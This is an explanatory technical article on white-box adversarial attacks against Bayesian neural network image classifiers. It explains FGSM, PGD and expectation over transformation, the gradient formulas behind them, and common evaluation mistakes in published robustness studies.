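# White-box adversarial attacks on Bayesian neural networks: FGSM, PGD and expectation over transformation

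## Bayesian neural networks and what a white-box attacker knows

The weights of a Bayesian neural network follow a probability distribution instead of having fixed values. To classify an image, the network averages the predictions of many ordinary networks sampled from that distribution. An adversarial attack makes a small, calculated change to an image so that a classifier mislabels it, and the attack is white-box when the attacker has full access to the classifier. The two standard white-box attacks, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD), use the gradient of the network's loss to determine which way to change each pixel. Each sampled network has a different gradient, so an attacker usually uses expectation over transformation (EOT), which targets the average over the sampled networks instead of a single one.

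Researchers have argued since at least 2017 about whether Bayesian neural networks withstand adversarial attacks better than ordinary networks. Much of the disagreement depends on how they ran their attacks and what they counted as success.

### Adversarial examples, budgets and robust accuracy

Many of the experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and each pixel has three colour values, so a classifier receives an image as a list of 3,072 numbers. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

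In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) define an adversarial example as an altered image x′ that is close to the original x under some measure of distance, but that the classifier assigns to a class other than the true one. The maximum allowed distance is called the budget, written ε. Under the l-infinity norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest single change, a budget of 8/255 lets each of the image's 3,072 values change by up to 8 brightness levels, so a value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. All 3,072 values may change at once, and a person still sees the same photograph.

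Budgets differ a lot between datasets. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) use 8/255 (about 0.03) for CIFAR-10, 0.1 for FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and 0.3 for MNIST (handwritten digits). They chose these values because they are customary, and standard networks fail completely at them. The MNIST budget is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 one, so a robustness figure means little without its dataset, norm and ε.

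Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after the attack. If an attack on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images leaves 500 correct, robust accuracy is 5%, which is worse than the 10% expected from random guessing. The figure depends on the attack as much as on the network, and a badly built attack makes the network look more robust than it is. Athalye and colleagues point out that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while the defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

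### From one network to a distribution over networks

Ordinary training looks for a single setting of the weights w that fits the training data D. The Bayesian approach starts with a prior p(w), a distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before any data come in. This is usually a plain Gaussian centred on zero. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the likelihood p(D|w), which measures how well each setting of the weights explains the data:

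$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

The resulting distribution, called the posterior, spreads its probability over the many different weight settings that fit the training images about equally well. A single sample from it, called a draw, is a complete, ordinary network.

To classify a new image x, the Bayesian network uses the mean prediction. In theory this is an integral over every possible setting of the weights. In practice it is an average over M draws:

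$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y \mid x, w_i)$$

Each draw turns its raw scores into class probabilities, which are then averaged. If one draw gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, the mean prediction for "cat" is 0.55. The network predicts the class with the highest average. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, found much larger disagreements on some CIFAR-10 test images, where successive draws switched between giving the true class a probability near 1 and a probability near 0. The robust accuracy that Feng and colleagues report for a Bayesian network is the accuracy of the mean prediction over 100 draws.

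Nobody can compute p(D), an integral with one dimension for each weight in the network, often millions. Every practical Bayesian network therefore uses an approximate posterior, and this is nearly always what "the posterior" means in an experimental paper.

### Four ways to obtain draws

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) builds a chain of weight settings in which each setting depends only on the one before, and the chain's long-run distribution is the posterior. As *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains, methods of this kind need only a function proportional to the posterior, so p(D) does not have to be computed. HMC treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random push and simulates its motion over a surface defined by the posterior. The particle's final position is the candidate for the next draw, and an accept-or-reject test corrects for errors in the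 simulation. Each small step of the simulation requires a gradient over the whole training set. On CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network, Izmailov and colleagues needed 70,248 steps per draw. They spread the work over 512 of Google's TPU chips and kept 720 draws. The total computation was equal to more than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data.

That amount of computation explains why HMC appears in attack studies only on small networks. Feng and colleagues ran it on a network of about 100,000 weights, and on MNIST they took 20 steps per draw and kept 100 draws. HMC is exact only in the limit of a long run. Even allowing for the smaller network, 20 steps per draw give much less assurance than 70,248 that the chain has reached the true posterior, so HMC's reputation as the gold standard is less justified for such short runs.

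Mean-field variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It assumes that each weight has its own independent Gaussian, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and adjusts these until the combined distribution q(w) is as close as possible to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The training objective is the evidence lower bound:

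$$\text{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. Since log p(D) equals the ELBO plus the KL divergence from q to the posterior, and log p(D) does not depend on q, raising the ELBO reduces that divergence. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues introduced Bayes by Backprop, which does this using gradients, in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015). Other papers call the method parameter-space variational inference, or PSVI.

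Drawing weights from a mean-field posterior takes little computation, since each weight is μ plus standard Gaussian noise multiplied by σ. However, the network has to store twice as many parameters, and the assumption that the weights are independent is false. In *ADV-BNN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) concede that weights within one convolutional filter seem to be highly correlated, but they accept the error for speed. They also multiply the KL term by a factor between 0 and 1, because at full strength it can overwhelm the data term when the network is large or the dataset is small. The data term alone is optimized by putting all the probability on the single best-fitting setting of the weights, so a smaller factor leaves less to stop a nominally Bayesian network from collapsing towards an ordinary one.

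Monte Carlo (MC) dropout gets its draws from dropout, which many networks already use to prevent overfitting. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step, and practitioners normally disable it at test time. MC dropout leaves it on at test time, so each random pattern of switched-off units gives one draw. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that training with dropout before every weight layer is mathematically equivalent to approximate inference in a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model built from layers of random functions. Training requires no extra computation, and M draws require M passes through the network. All the draws share one underlying set of weights.

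Function-space variational inference (FSVI) starts from the observation that predictions depend on the function a network computes, and that a prior over millions of weights is a clumsy way to say anything about that function. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, keep the first term of the ELBO and change the second, so that it compares distributions over functions:

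$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(f)\,\|\,p(f)\big)$$

Nobody can compute this KL term exactly either. Rudner and colleagues approximate it by replacing the network, for this term only, with a linear expansion around its mean weights. This makes the outputs Gaussian, so the divergence has a formula. They evaluate it on batches of extra images called context points. For a CIFAR-10 network, they took these from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and chose a prior that is highly uncertain on them, so training pushes the network toward uncertain predictions on images unlike its training data. To draw a prediction, they still sample weights from a mean-field Gaussian and run the full network. The method also requires context images and extra derivatives for the linear expansion, and its estimate of the objective is biased.

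### Architecture and inference method are separate choices

A network's architecture is how its layers are connected. VGG stacks convolutional layers one after another. ResNet adds shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it, and DenseNet passes each layer's output to many later layers. The inference method is the procedure for getting a distribution over the weights. Researchers can pair almost any architecture with any inference method, except where HMC would take too much computation.

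The literature tends to blur the distinction between architecture and inference method. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Uchendu, Menart and colleagues, 2021) studies "multiple Bayesian neural architectures", including BayesianVGG and BNN-DenseNet, which both use mean-field variational inference. A difference in robustness between these two is therefore evidence about VGG and DenseNet, and perhaps about the different optimisers used to train them, but not about Bayesian inference. The useful comparison for that in the study is between BNN-DenseNet and a plain DenseNet.

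Feng and colleagues vary the architecture and the inference method separately. They apply all four inference methods to a four-layer convolutional network and all but HMC to an 18-layer ResNet, and they compare the Bayesian versions of each with an ordinary network of the same architecture. When the architecture is fixed, any remaining difference comes from the inference method and the training recipe that goes with it.

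### What the attacker knows

Athalye and colleagues give the attacker full access to the classifier, including its architecture and weights, and to any defence applied to it. The attacker lacks only the outcome of any randomness at test time, but knows its distribution. Feng and colleagues describe the Bayesian version, in which the attacker knows the whole model and can sample from its posterior.

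What a white-box attacker knows depends on the inference method. For a mean-field network, the attacker has the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every weight. For MC dropout, they have the weights and the dropout rate, and for HMC, the stored draws of the weights. They can take as many draws as their compute allows and calculate gradients through all of them, and they normally know the image's true class. They cannot know which draws the defender will use, because the defender samples the weights and classifies the altered image only after the attacker has committed to it.

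Keeping the draws secret gives limited protection when the defender averages many of them. A predicted probability lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation across draws is at most 0.5, and the average of M independent draws has a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√M, or 0.05 for 100 draws. An attacker who pushes the true mean prediction well past the boundary between two classes will therefore almost always succeed, whichever 100 draws the defender uses. The hidden randomness matters a good deal when the defender predicts from a single draw. If the defender stores a fixed set of HMC draws and always averages over the whole set, there is no randomness to hide.

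### Why anyone expects robustness

Averaging over weight draws is one reason a Bayesian network might be harder to attack. An attack on an ordinary network exploits the weaknesses of one set of weights. If different draws have different weaknesses, a perturbation that fools one may not fool the rest, and the mean prediction can stay correct. Uchendu and colleagues hypothesise that single-valued weights are a cause of vulnerability, and Liu and colleagues built their defence in the hope that random weights would give stronger protection. Some theorists go further and argue that the draws' gradients cancel out, which would leave the attacker with no direction to follow. All of this depends on the draws having different weaknesses. Mean-field draws scatter around a single centre and MC dropout draws share their weights, so the draws in either method could plausibly have weaknesses in common.

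The other reason is uncertainty. Training data constrain the draws to agree on familiar images but leave them free to disagree elsewhere. If adversarial images lie away from the data, a Bayesian network should be uncertain about them where an ordinary network would be confidently wrong. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017) started from this idea in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* and attacked four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST. As the budget grew, accuracy fell rapidly and the networks' uncertainty rose. The two findings are compatible because robust accuracy counts a wrong answer as wrong however uncertain the network is. Uncertainty might help to detect an attack, but that is a separate claim from robustness.

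A Bayesian network is also not necessarily more uncertain on inputs unlike its training data. Rudner and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each network's uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. A score of 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation.

| Network (ResNet-18) | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 (%) | Separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 |
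|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.19 | 94.65 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 89.98 | 92.14 |
| MC dropout | 93.55 | 92.44 |
| FSVI, single-colour context images | 93.35 | 94.76 |
| FSVI, CIFAR-100 context images | 93.57 | 98.07 |

The ordinary network did better than both mean-field inference and MC dropout at what Bayesian networks are supposed to be good at. FSVI did clearly better only when its context points were real photographs, so a large part of its advantage seems to come from the designers' choice of context points.

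A more faithful posterior may not help either. Izmailov and colleagues tested their HMC network on CIFAR-10 images corrupted in 16 ways. It was the least robust of the methods they compared, and a single ordinary network outperformed it at high corruption intensities, even though HMC had performed best on clean images. A network could in principle fail on random corruption and still withstand attacks, but the result makes it hard to assume that good Bayesian inference produces robustness. Feng and colleagues therefore treat robustness as a hypothesis to test with attacks on the mean prediction.

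## How FGSM and PGD perturb an image under the l-infinity and l2 norms

FGSM and PGD were developed for ordinary networks. An attack on a Bayesian network works in almost the same way, apart from averaging over draws of the weights, so it is easier to start with a single fixed network.

### The problem both attacks try to solve

The predicted label gives an attacker little guidance, because it stays the same under most small changes to the image and then switches all at once. Attackers therefore try to raise the network's loss, which changes smoothly. They nearly always use the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the true class y. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a cat, the loss is about 0.1. If it gives "cat" only 0.1, the loss is about 2.3. For an image x, a perturbation δ and a budget ε, the attacker's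 problem is

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, base both attack and defence on this maximisation. The attacker solves it for a given network, and adversarial training adjusts the weights to keep the maximum low.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a large network, because the loss is an irregular function of thousands of pixel values. Very close to x, however, the loss is almost a straight slope. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with one entry for each pixel value, then

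$$L(x+\delta, y) \approx L(x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

The attacker now only has to make the sum as large as possible, and the answer depends on the norm.

Under the l-infinity norm each pixel value can move by up to ε whatever the others do, so the attacker can deal with them one at a time. The term g_i δ_i is largest when δ_i is +ε for a positive g_i and −ε for a negative one:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \text{gain} \approx \epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

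This is FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs one gradient computation and uses only the sign of each slope, so a pixel value with a slope of 0.001 moves as far as one with a slope of 10. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) points out that if the slope is exactly zero, every allowed change is equally good under the linear approximation. By convention, FGSM leaves that value unchanged.

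The l2 norm measures the ordinary length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. All the pixel values now draw on one shared budget, and it pays to spend more of it where the slope is steep. The sum of g_i δ_i equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them, so the best perturbation points along the gradient and uses the whole budget:

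$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{gain} \approx \epsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls this one-step attack Fast Gradient L2. For a smooth loss, both steps fall short of the true maximum by an amount of order ε², according to a lemma in *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018). Halving ε therefore halves the gain in loss but cuts the error to about a quarter.

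In an example with three pixel values, the gradient is (0.6, −0.1, 0.3) and the budget is 0.1. The gradient's length is √0.46, or about 0.678.

| Norm | Best perturbation | Linear gain in loss |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (0.100, −0.100, 0.100) | 0.060 + 0.010 + 0.030 = 0.100 |
| l2 | (0.088, −0.015, 0.044) | 0.1 × 0.678 = 0.068 |

The l-infinity attack gains more here only because its budget allows a larger perturbation. Its perturbation has an l2 length of 0.173, and an l2 attack with that budget would gain 0.117.

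### Why such small changes are enough

Goodfellow and colleagues used a single linear unit, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results, to explain why FGSM is effective. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, shifting every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, a budget of 8/255 and weights of magnitude 0.01, the output changes by about 0.96. If the signs of the shifts are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the typical change is smaller by a factor of √3072, or about 55. This is why an attack can make a network misclassify an image even when random noise of the same size does not.

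For logistic regression, a linear classifier, FGSM gives the exact worst-case perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. With the same budget, a multi-layer network misclassified 89.4% of MNIST images, with an average confidence of 97.6% on those errors. They took this as evidence that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

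Their formula suggests that the damage grows in proportion to the number of pixel values. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. A unit with n inputs usually starts training with weights of a size proportional to 1/√n, so the damage from a fixed l-infinity budget grows like √n. They proved this for untrained networks and found experimentally that it persists after training, though strong regularisation weakens it.

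### PGD step by step

PGD replaces the single jump with many short steps and computes a new gradient at each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already run FGSM repeatedly, and Mądry and colleagues made the method, started from random points, the standard test. Despite its name it climbs the loss, which is the same as descending the negative loss. With a step size α and K iterations, it works like this:

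1. Start at a random point in the allowed region. For l-infinity, add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value. For l2, add a random perturbation of length at most ε.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at the current image, using the true class.
3. Take a step uphill: add α sign(g) for l-infinity, or α g/‖g‖₂ for l2.
4. Project the result onto the ball of radius ε around the original image, which means moving it to the nearest allowed point if it has left the ball.
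5. Clip every pixel value to the valid range from 0 to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until K iterations are complete, and then classify the final image.

Both projections have simple formulas. If x is the original image and x′ the image after the uphill step, the l-infinity projection clips each pixel value separately:

$$x'_i \leftarrow \min\big(\max(x'_i,\; x_i - \epsilon),\; x_i + \epsilon\big)$$

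The l2 projection shrinks the whole perturbation δ = x′ − x if it is too long and otherwise leaves it alone:

$$x' \leftarrow x + \delta \cdot \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\epsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)$$

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the perturbation has reached (0.12, −0.05, 0.09). The l-infinity projection changes only the first entry, to 0.10. The perturbation's l2 length is about 0.158, so the l2 projection multiplies all three entries by 0.63 and gives (0.076, −0.032, 0.057). Clipping to valid pixel values afterwards keeps the perturbation within ε, because the original pixels are valid and clipping can only move a pixel closer to its original value.

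The ball in step 4 has to stay centred on the original image. The PGD formula printed by Uchendu and colleagues instead centres the clipping on the previous iterate. A step smaller than ε always stays inside that ball, so the clipping has no effect, and 40 steps of 0.01 could shift a pixel value by 0.4 whatever the budget. Feng and colleagues note that the study has no public code, so outsiders cannot check whether the experiments used the formula as printed. If the experiments did, the attacks were stronger than their stated budgets. Liu and colleagues write the projection correctly, but they start from the original image instead of a random point.

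### Where FGSM fails and PGD succeeds

FGSM relies on the slope of the loss staying constant from the original image to the edge of the budget. Suppose that changing one pixel value by δ raises the loss by δ − 10δ². The initial slope is 1, so with a budget of 0.1, a linear approximation gives a gain of 0.1. FGSM moves directly to δ = 0.1, where the actual gain is zero. PGD, started at the original image with steps of 0.025, moves first to 0.025, where the slope is still 0.5, and then to 0.05, where the slope is zero. It stops there, at the maximum gain of 0.025.

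Real networks bend in this way. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that in piecewise-linear networks, an image and its FGSM version usually lie on different linear pieces. The networks were also significantly more non-linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one, which counts against the simple linear explanation of adversarial examples. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that the linear term dominated in their experiments. Differences in budget size probably explain much of the disagreement. Mądry and colleagues observed that with small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same images as PGD. With larger budgets, they found that good perturbations align less and less with the initial gradient, and some even point partly against it.

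The gap between FGSM and PGD results can be very large at the usual budgets. On MNIST with a budget of 0.3, Feng and colleagues' ordinary four-layer network kept 37.18% robust accuracy under FGSM and 1.10% under 40-step PGD. The Bayesian (FSVI) version of the same architecture kept 41.94% and 0.60%. Someone who ran only FGSM would wrongly conclude that the Bayesian network was a little more robust and that both networks had some real resistance.

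A network can also learn to resist only FGSM. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images with large budgets, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of perturbations that FGSM produces and were not robust to PGD. They also criticise Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 but tested their defence only with FGSM. An attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be 70% accurate against every attack within that budget.

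### Step size, iterations and restarts

The step size and the number of iterations determine how far PGD can travel. With a budget of 0.3 and a step size of 0.01, PGD needs 30 steps to get from the original image to the edge of the ball and 60 to cross the ball. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 they trained against PGD with 7 steps of 2 brightness levels and a budget of 8. Both settings allow enough steps to reach the edge from the centre.

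Steps can also be too large. Under l-infinity, a step of at least 2ε sends every pixel value with a non-zero gradient to one end of its allowed range, wherever it was before, so PGD moves between corners of the ball without testing points inside it. Feng and colleagues found that published code for attacking a Bayesian network used a step size far above its budget, which had this effect.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, criticise PGD's fixed step size. It does not guarantee convergence even on convex problems, and in their tests the loss usually levelled off after a few iterations. Runs with extremely small steps were the exception, but their final loss was no higher. An attack with 1,000 iterations may therefore be hardly stronger than one with 50.

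Their alternative, Auto-PGD, adds momentum and starts with a step of 2ε. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps have raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, then resumes from the best image found so far. Croce and Hein compared it with six versions of PGD, using steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum, on 43 networks trained for l-infinity robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks, but the average difference was small, with robust accuracy of 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4. Auto-PGD did worse mainly on networks where the 2ε step worked best because the defence had masked its gradients, making them useless to the attacker even though adversarial images existed nearby. If huge steps beat moderate ones, the gradients may therefore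 be masked. Auto-PGD is still in use, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the remedy for PGD's fixed step.

The choice of loss made a bigger difference than the step size. When a network is almost certain of the true class, p_y rounds to exactly 1 in the computer's arithmetic and the cross-entropy gradient becomes zero. The sign step then leaves the image unchanged, and the l2 step divides zero by zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient vanished this way for almost every pixel value, so PGD had no effect on it. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant, which leaves every predicted class unchanged, made the attack work again. They also proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores, which divides the gap between the true class's score and the highest wrong score by the gap between the first and third highest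 scores. Switching to this loss lowered average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD from 54.00% to 48.53%.

A restart runs the whole attack again from a new random point, and the defender gets credit for an image only if the network classifies it correctly after every run. Mądry and colleagues report how their adversarially trained MNIST network fared as they spent more computation at a budget of 0.3:

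| Attack | Steps | Runs per image | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6 |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2 |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8 |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4 |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3 |

On CIFAR-10, Madry et al.'s adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Croce and Hein's results are reasonably consistent with this conjecture for networks with usable gradients, where Auto-PGD's advantage is modest, but not for networks with masked gradients. Their full set of attacks, AutoAttack, includes one that uses no gradients, and it lowered the robust accuracy of 13 published models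 by more than ten percentage points.

Restarts need extra care when the classifier is random. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) warns that a random classifier will eventually misclassify a clean image if it is tested often enough. If fresh draws of the weights misclassify a clean image 2% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in 20 independent tries is 33%. An evaluator who counts any single failure as a successful attack would therefore include errors that the perturbation didn't cause. Averaging over many draws before each classification makes these errors much rarer.

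### Comparing budgets across norms

An l-infinity budget and an l2 budget with the same number are very different. If each of d pixel values changes by at most ε, the l2 length of the perturbation is at most

$$\sqrt{\epsilon^2 + \epsilon^2 + \dots + \epsilon^2} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$$

The l-infinity ball of radius ε fits inside an l2 ball of radius ε√d, and its corners lie on the surface of the larger ball. FGSM moves the image to one of these corners unless clipping interferes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recommend the same √d scaling for l2 budgets because it keeps the typical change per pixel constant.

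| Images | Pixel values (d) | l-infinity budget | Matching l2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 grey | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 colour | 3,072 | 0.07 | 3.9 |
| 224 × 224 colour | 150,528 | 0.07 | 27 |

The match is only rough, because the l2 ball contains the whole l-infinity ball and also many larger changes concentrated on a few pixels. An l2 budget of 4, for example, is enough to change 16 pixel values from completely dark to completely bright. A network's true robust accuracy at the matching l2 budget therefore cannot be higher than at the l-infinity budget, and it may be much lower. Mądry and colleagues tested their MNIST network under l2 attacks and judged that perturbations of length 4.5, only about half the matching budget of 8.4, could already confuse a person.

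The same l2 budget allows a smaller change per pixel value on a larger image, which matters when a study uses two datasets. Uchendu and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks and networks that classify 224 × 224 photographs of aircraft, using l2 budgets from 0 to 4 and l-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.07 for both. Spread evenly, an l2 budget of 4 changes each pixel value by about 18 brightness levels out of 255 on CIFAR-10, but by fewer than 3 on the aircraft photographs. By Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' scaling, a fixed l-infinity budget raises the loss about seven times as much on the larger images, while a fixed l2 budget raises it by roughly the same amount on both. An aircraft network could therefore look much more robust to l2 attacks than to l-infinity attacks just because of the chosen ranges. Allowing the same change per pixel value as on CIFAR-10 would have required l2 budgets up to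 28 for the aircraft photographs.

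## Expectation over transformation: attacking the average of many networks

Researchers first developed expectation over transformation (EOT) to make physical objects that fool a classifier, which explains some of the confusion about how to use it on Bayesian networks.

### From printed turtles to randomised defences

An adversarial image that works as a digital file often stops working once someone prints it and photographs the print, because the camera angle, the lighting and the noise all change the pixels. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, treated these changes as random transformations t from a distribution T. They looked for a single altered image x′ that would fool the classifier under most of them. Their attacks were targeted, meaning that the attacker picks a wrong class y_t in advance and tries to make the classifier choose it.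 The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log p(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{while keeping } \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] \text{ small}$$

where d measures how different two images look. At each gradient step they sampled transformations, computed the gradient through each one and averaged the results. For solid objects, the transformation was a whole rendering process that turned a surface pattern into a picture from a random viewpoint. Each average then covered 40 views. Rendering was slow, so they reused up to 80% of the views from the previous step.

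They tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For 1,000 altered photographs, the classifier's output was the attacker's class under 96.4% of random transformations on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern designed to make the classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs from different viewpoints, it was classified as a rifle in 82, as another wrong class in 16 and as a kind of turtle in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was less successful, with 59 photographs classified as espresso and 10 classified correctly. In general, the wider the range of transformations, the larger the perturbation had to be.

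By 2018, several research groups had proposed deliberately random defences. One, by Xie and colleagues, randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its designers had attacked it with perturbations optimised for a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, and the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy. They thought an attack over many more patterns would be computationally impossible. But their perturbations had overfitted to the fixed set. When Athalye and colleagues sampled new patterns at every step of the attack in *Obfuscated Gradients*, accuracy fell to 0% with an l-infinity budget of 0.031.

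Another defence, stochastic activation pruning, is closer to a Bayesian network because its randomness is inside the classifier. It works much like dropout left on at test time, except that a unit's chance of being switched off depends on the size of its output. Its designers had tested it only with a single step along the gradient of one random pass. Athalye and colleagues summed the gradients of 10 random passes at each step and, after fixing a numerical problem, reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a budget of 0.031. When they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image in ten tries out of ten, accuracy was still below 10%.

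### In a Bayesian network, the weights are random

To apply EOT to a Bayesian network, the attacker replaces the random transformation t with the random weights w. The network receives the same image x′ every time, and p(y | x′, w) varies because w does. Since nothing transforms the image, the limit on the expected distance reduces to the usual budget, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

Uchendu and colleagues describe EOT in its original form, as an attack that generates transformed images so that even a slightly tilted image can fool the classifier. They report using an "ensemble size" of 30 against their Bayesian networks. This could mean 30 transformed images or 30 draws of the weights, and the code is not public, so outsiders cannot tell which.

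The difference affects how strong the attack was. If the code did transform the images, each pass through the network would probably have used new weights too, so the average would have covered the right randomness by accident. But the perturbation would also have had to work under tilts and shifts that the defender never applies. The turtle experiments suggest that this takes a larger perturbation, so with a fixed budget the attack would have been weaker than it needed to be, and the networks would have looked more robust than they were.

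Separately, the formula that Uchendu and colleagues print maximises the probability of the true class, which would make the image easier to classify. The original formula uses the attacker's chosen wrong class instead, so this is probably a slip in the write-up.

### Three gradients an attacker can follow

An attacker who averages over the weights must still choose which quantity to average. In 2017, Rawat and colleagues used the cross-entropy loss (under the name negative log-likelihood), reasoning that every classifier is meant to make few mistakes, whatever objective it was trained with. Adding the KL term from a mean-field network's training objective would not change the attacker's gradient, because that term does not depend on the test image.

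Let p_i be the probability that draw w_i gives to the true class y at the current image, and let g_i = −∇ log p_i be the gradient of that draw's loss with respect to the image. An attacker could use any of the following gradients.

- **One fresh draw per step.** The attacker samples one set of weights, follows its gradient g₁, and samples again at the next step.
- **The expected-loss gradient.** The attacker computes the gradient of each draw's loss and takes the plain average:

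$$g_{\text{loss}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} g_i$$

- **The mean-prediction gradient.** The attacker averages the probabilities first and then takes the gradient of the loss:

$$g_{\text{mean}} = -\nabla_x \log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\Big)$$

The one-draw gradient is a noisy estimate of the expected-loss gradient, but it is a biased estimate of the mean-prediction gradient because a single draw leaves nothing to average inside the logarithm. Running the one-draw attack for longer therefore doesn't turn it into an attack on the mean prediction.

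The chain rule shows how the expected-loss and mean-prediction gradients differ. Since ∇p_i = p_i ∇ log p_i = −p_i g_i,

$$g_{\text{mean}} = -\frac{\sum_i \nabla_x p_i}{\sum_j p_j} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}\; g_i$$

So the mean-prediction gradient is also an average of the draws' gradients, but each draw is weighted in proportion to p_i, the probability it gives to the true class. A draw that the attack has already fooled has a small p_i and so gets little weight, whereas the expected-loss gradient gives every draw the same weight of 1/M.

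The expected-loss gradient and the mean-prediction gradient can point in opposite directions. Suppose one draw gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. For some pixel value, the loss gradient is +0.1 in the first draw and −0.6 in the second. The expected-loss gradient is (0.1 − 0.6)/2 = −0.25, so the attacker darkens the pixel. The mean-prediction gradient is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.6 = +0.03, so the attacker brightens it. Brightening lowers the average probability of the true class, as the attacker intends. Darkening raises it, because the probability gained in the first draw exceeds the probability lost in the second.

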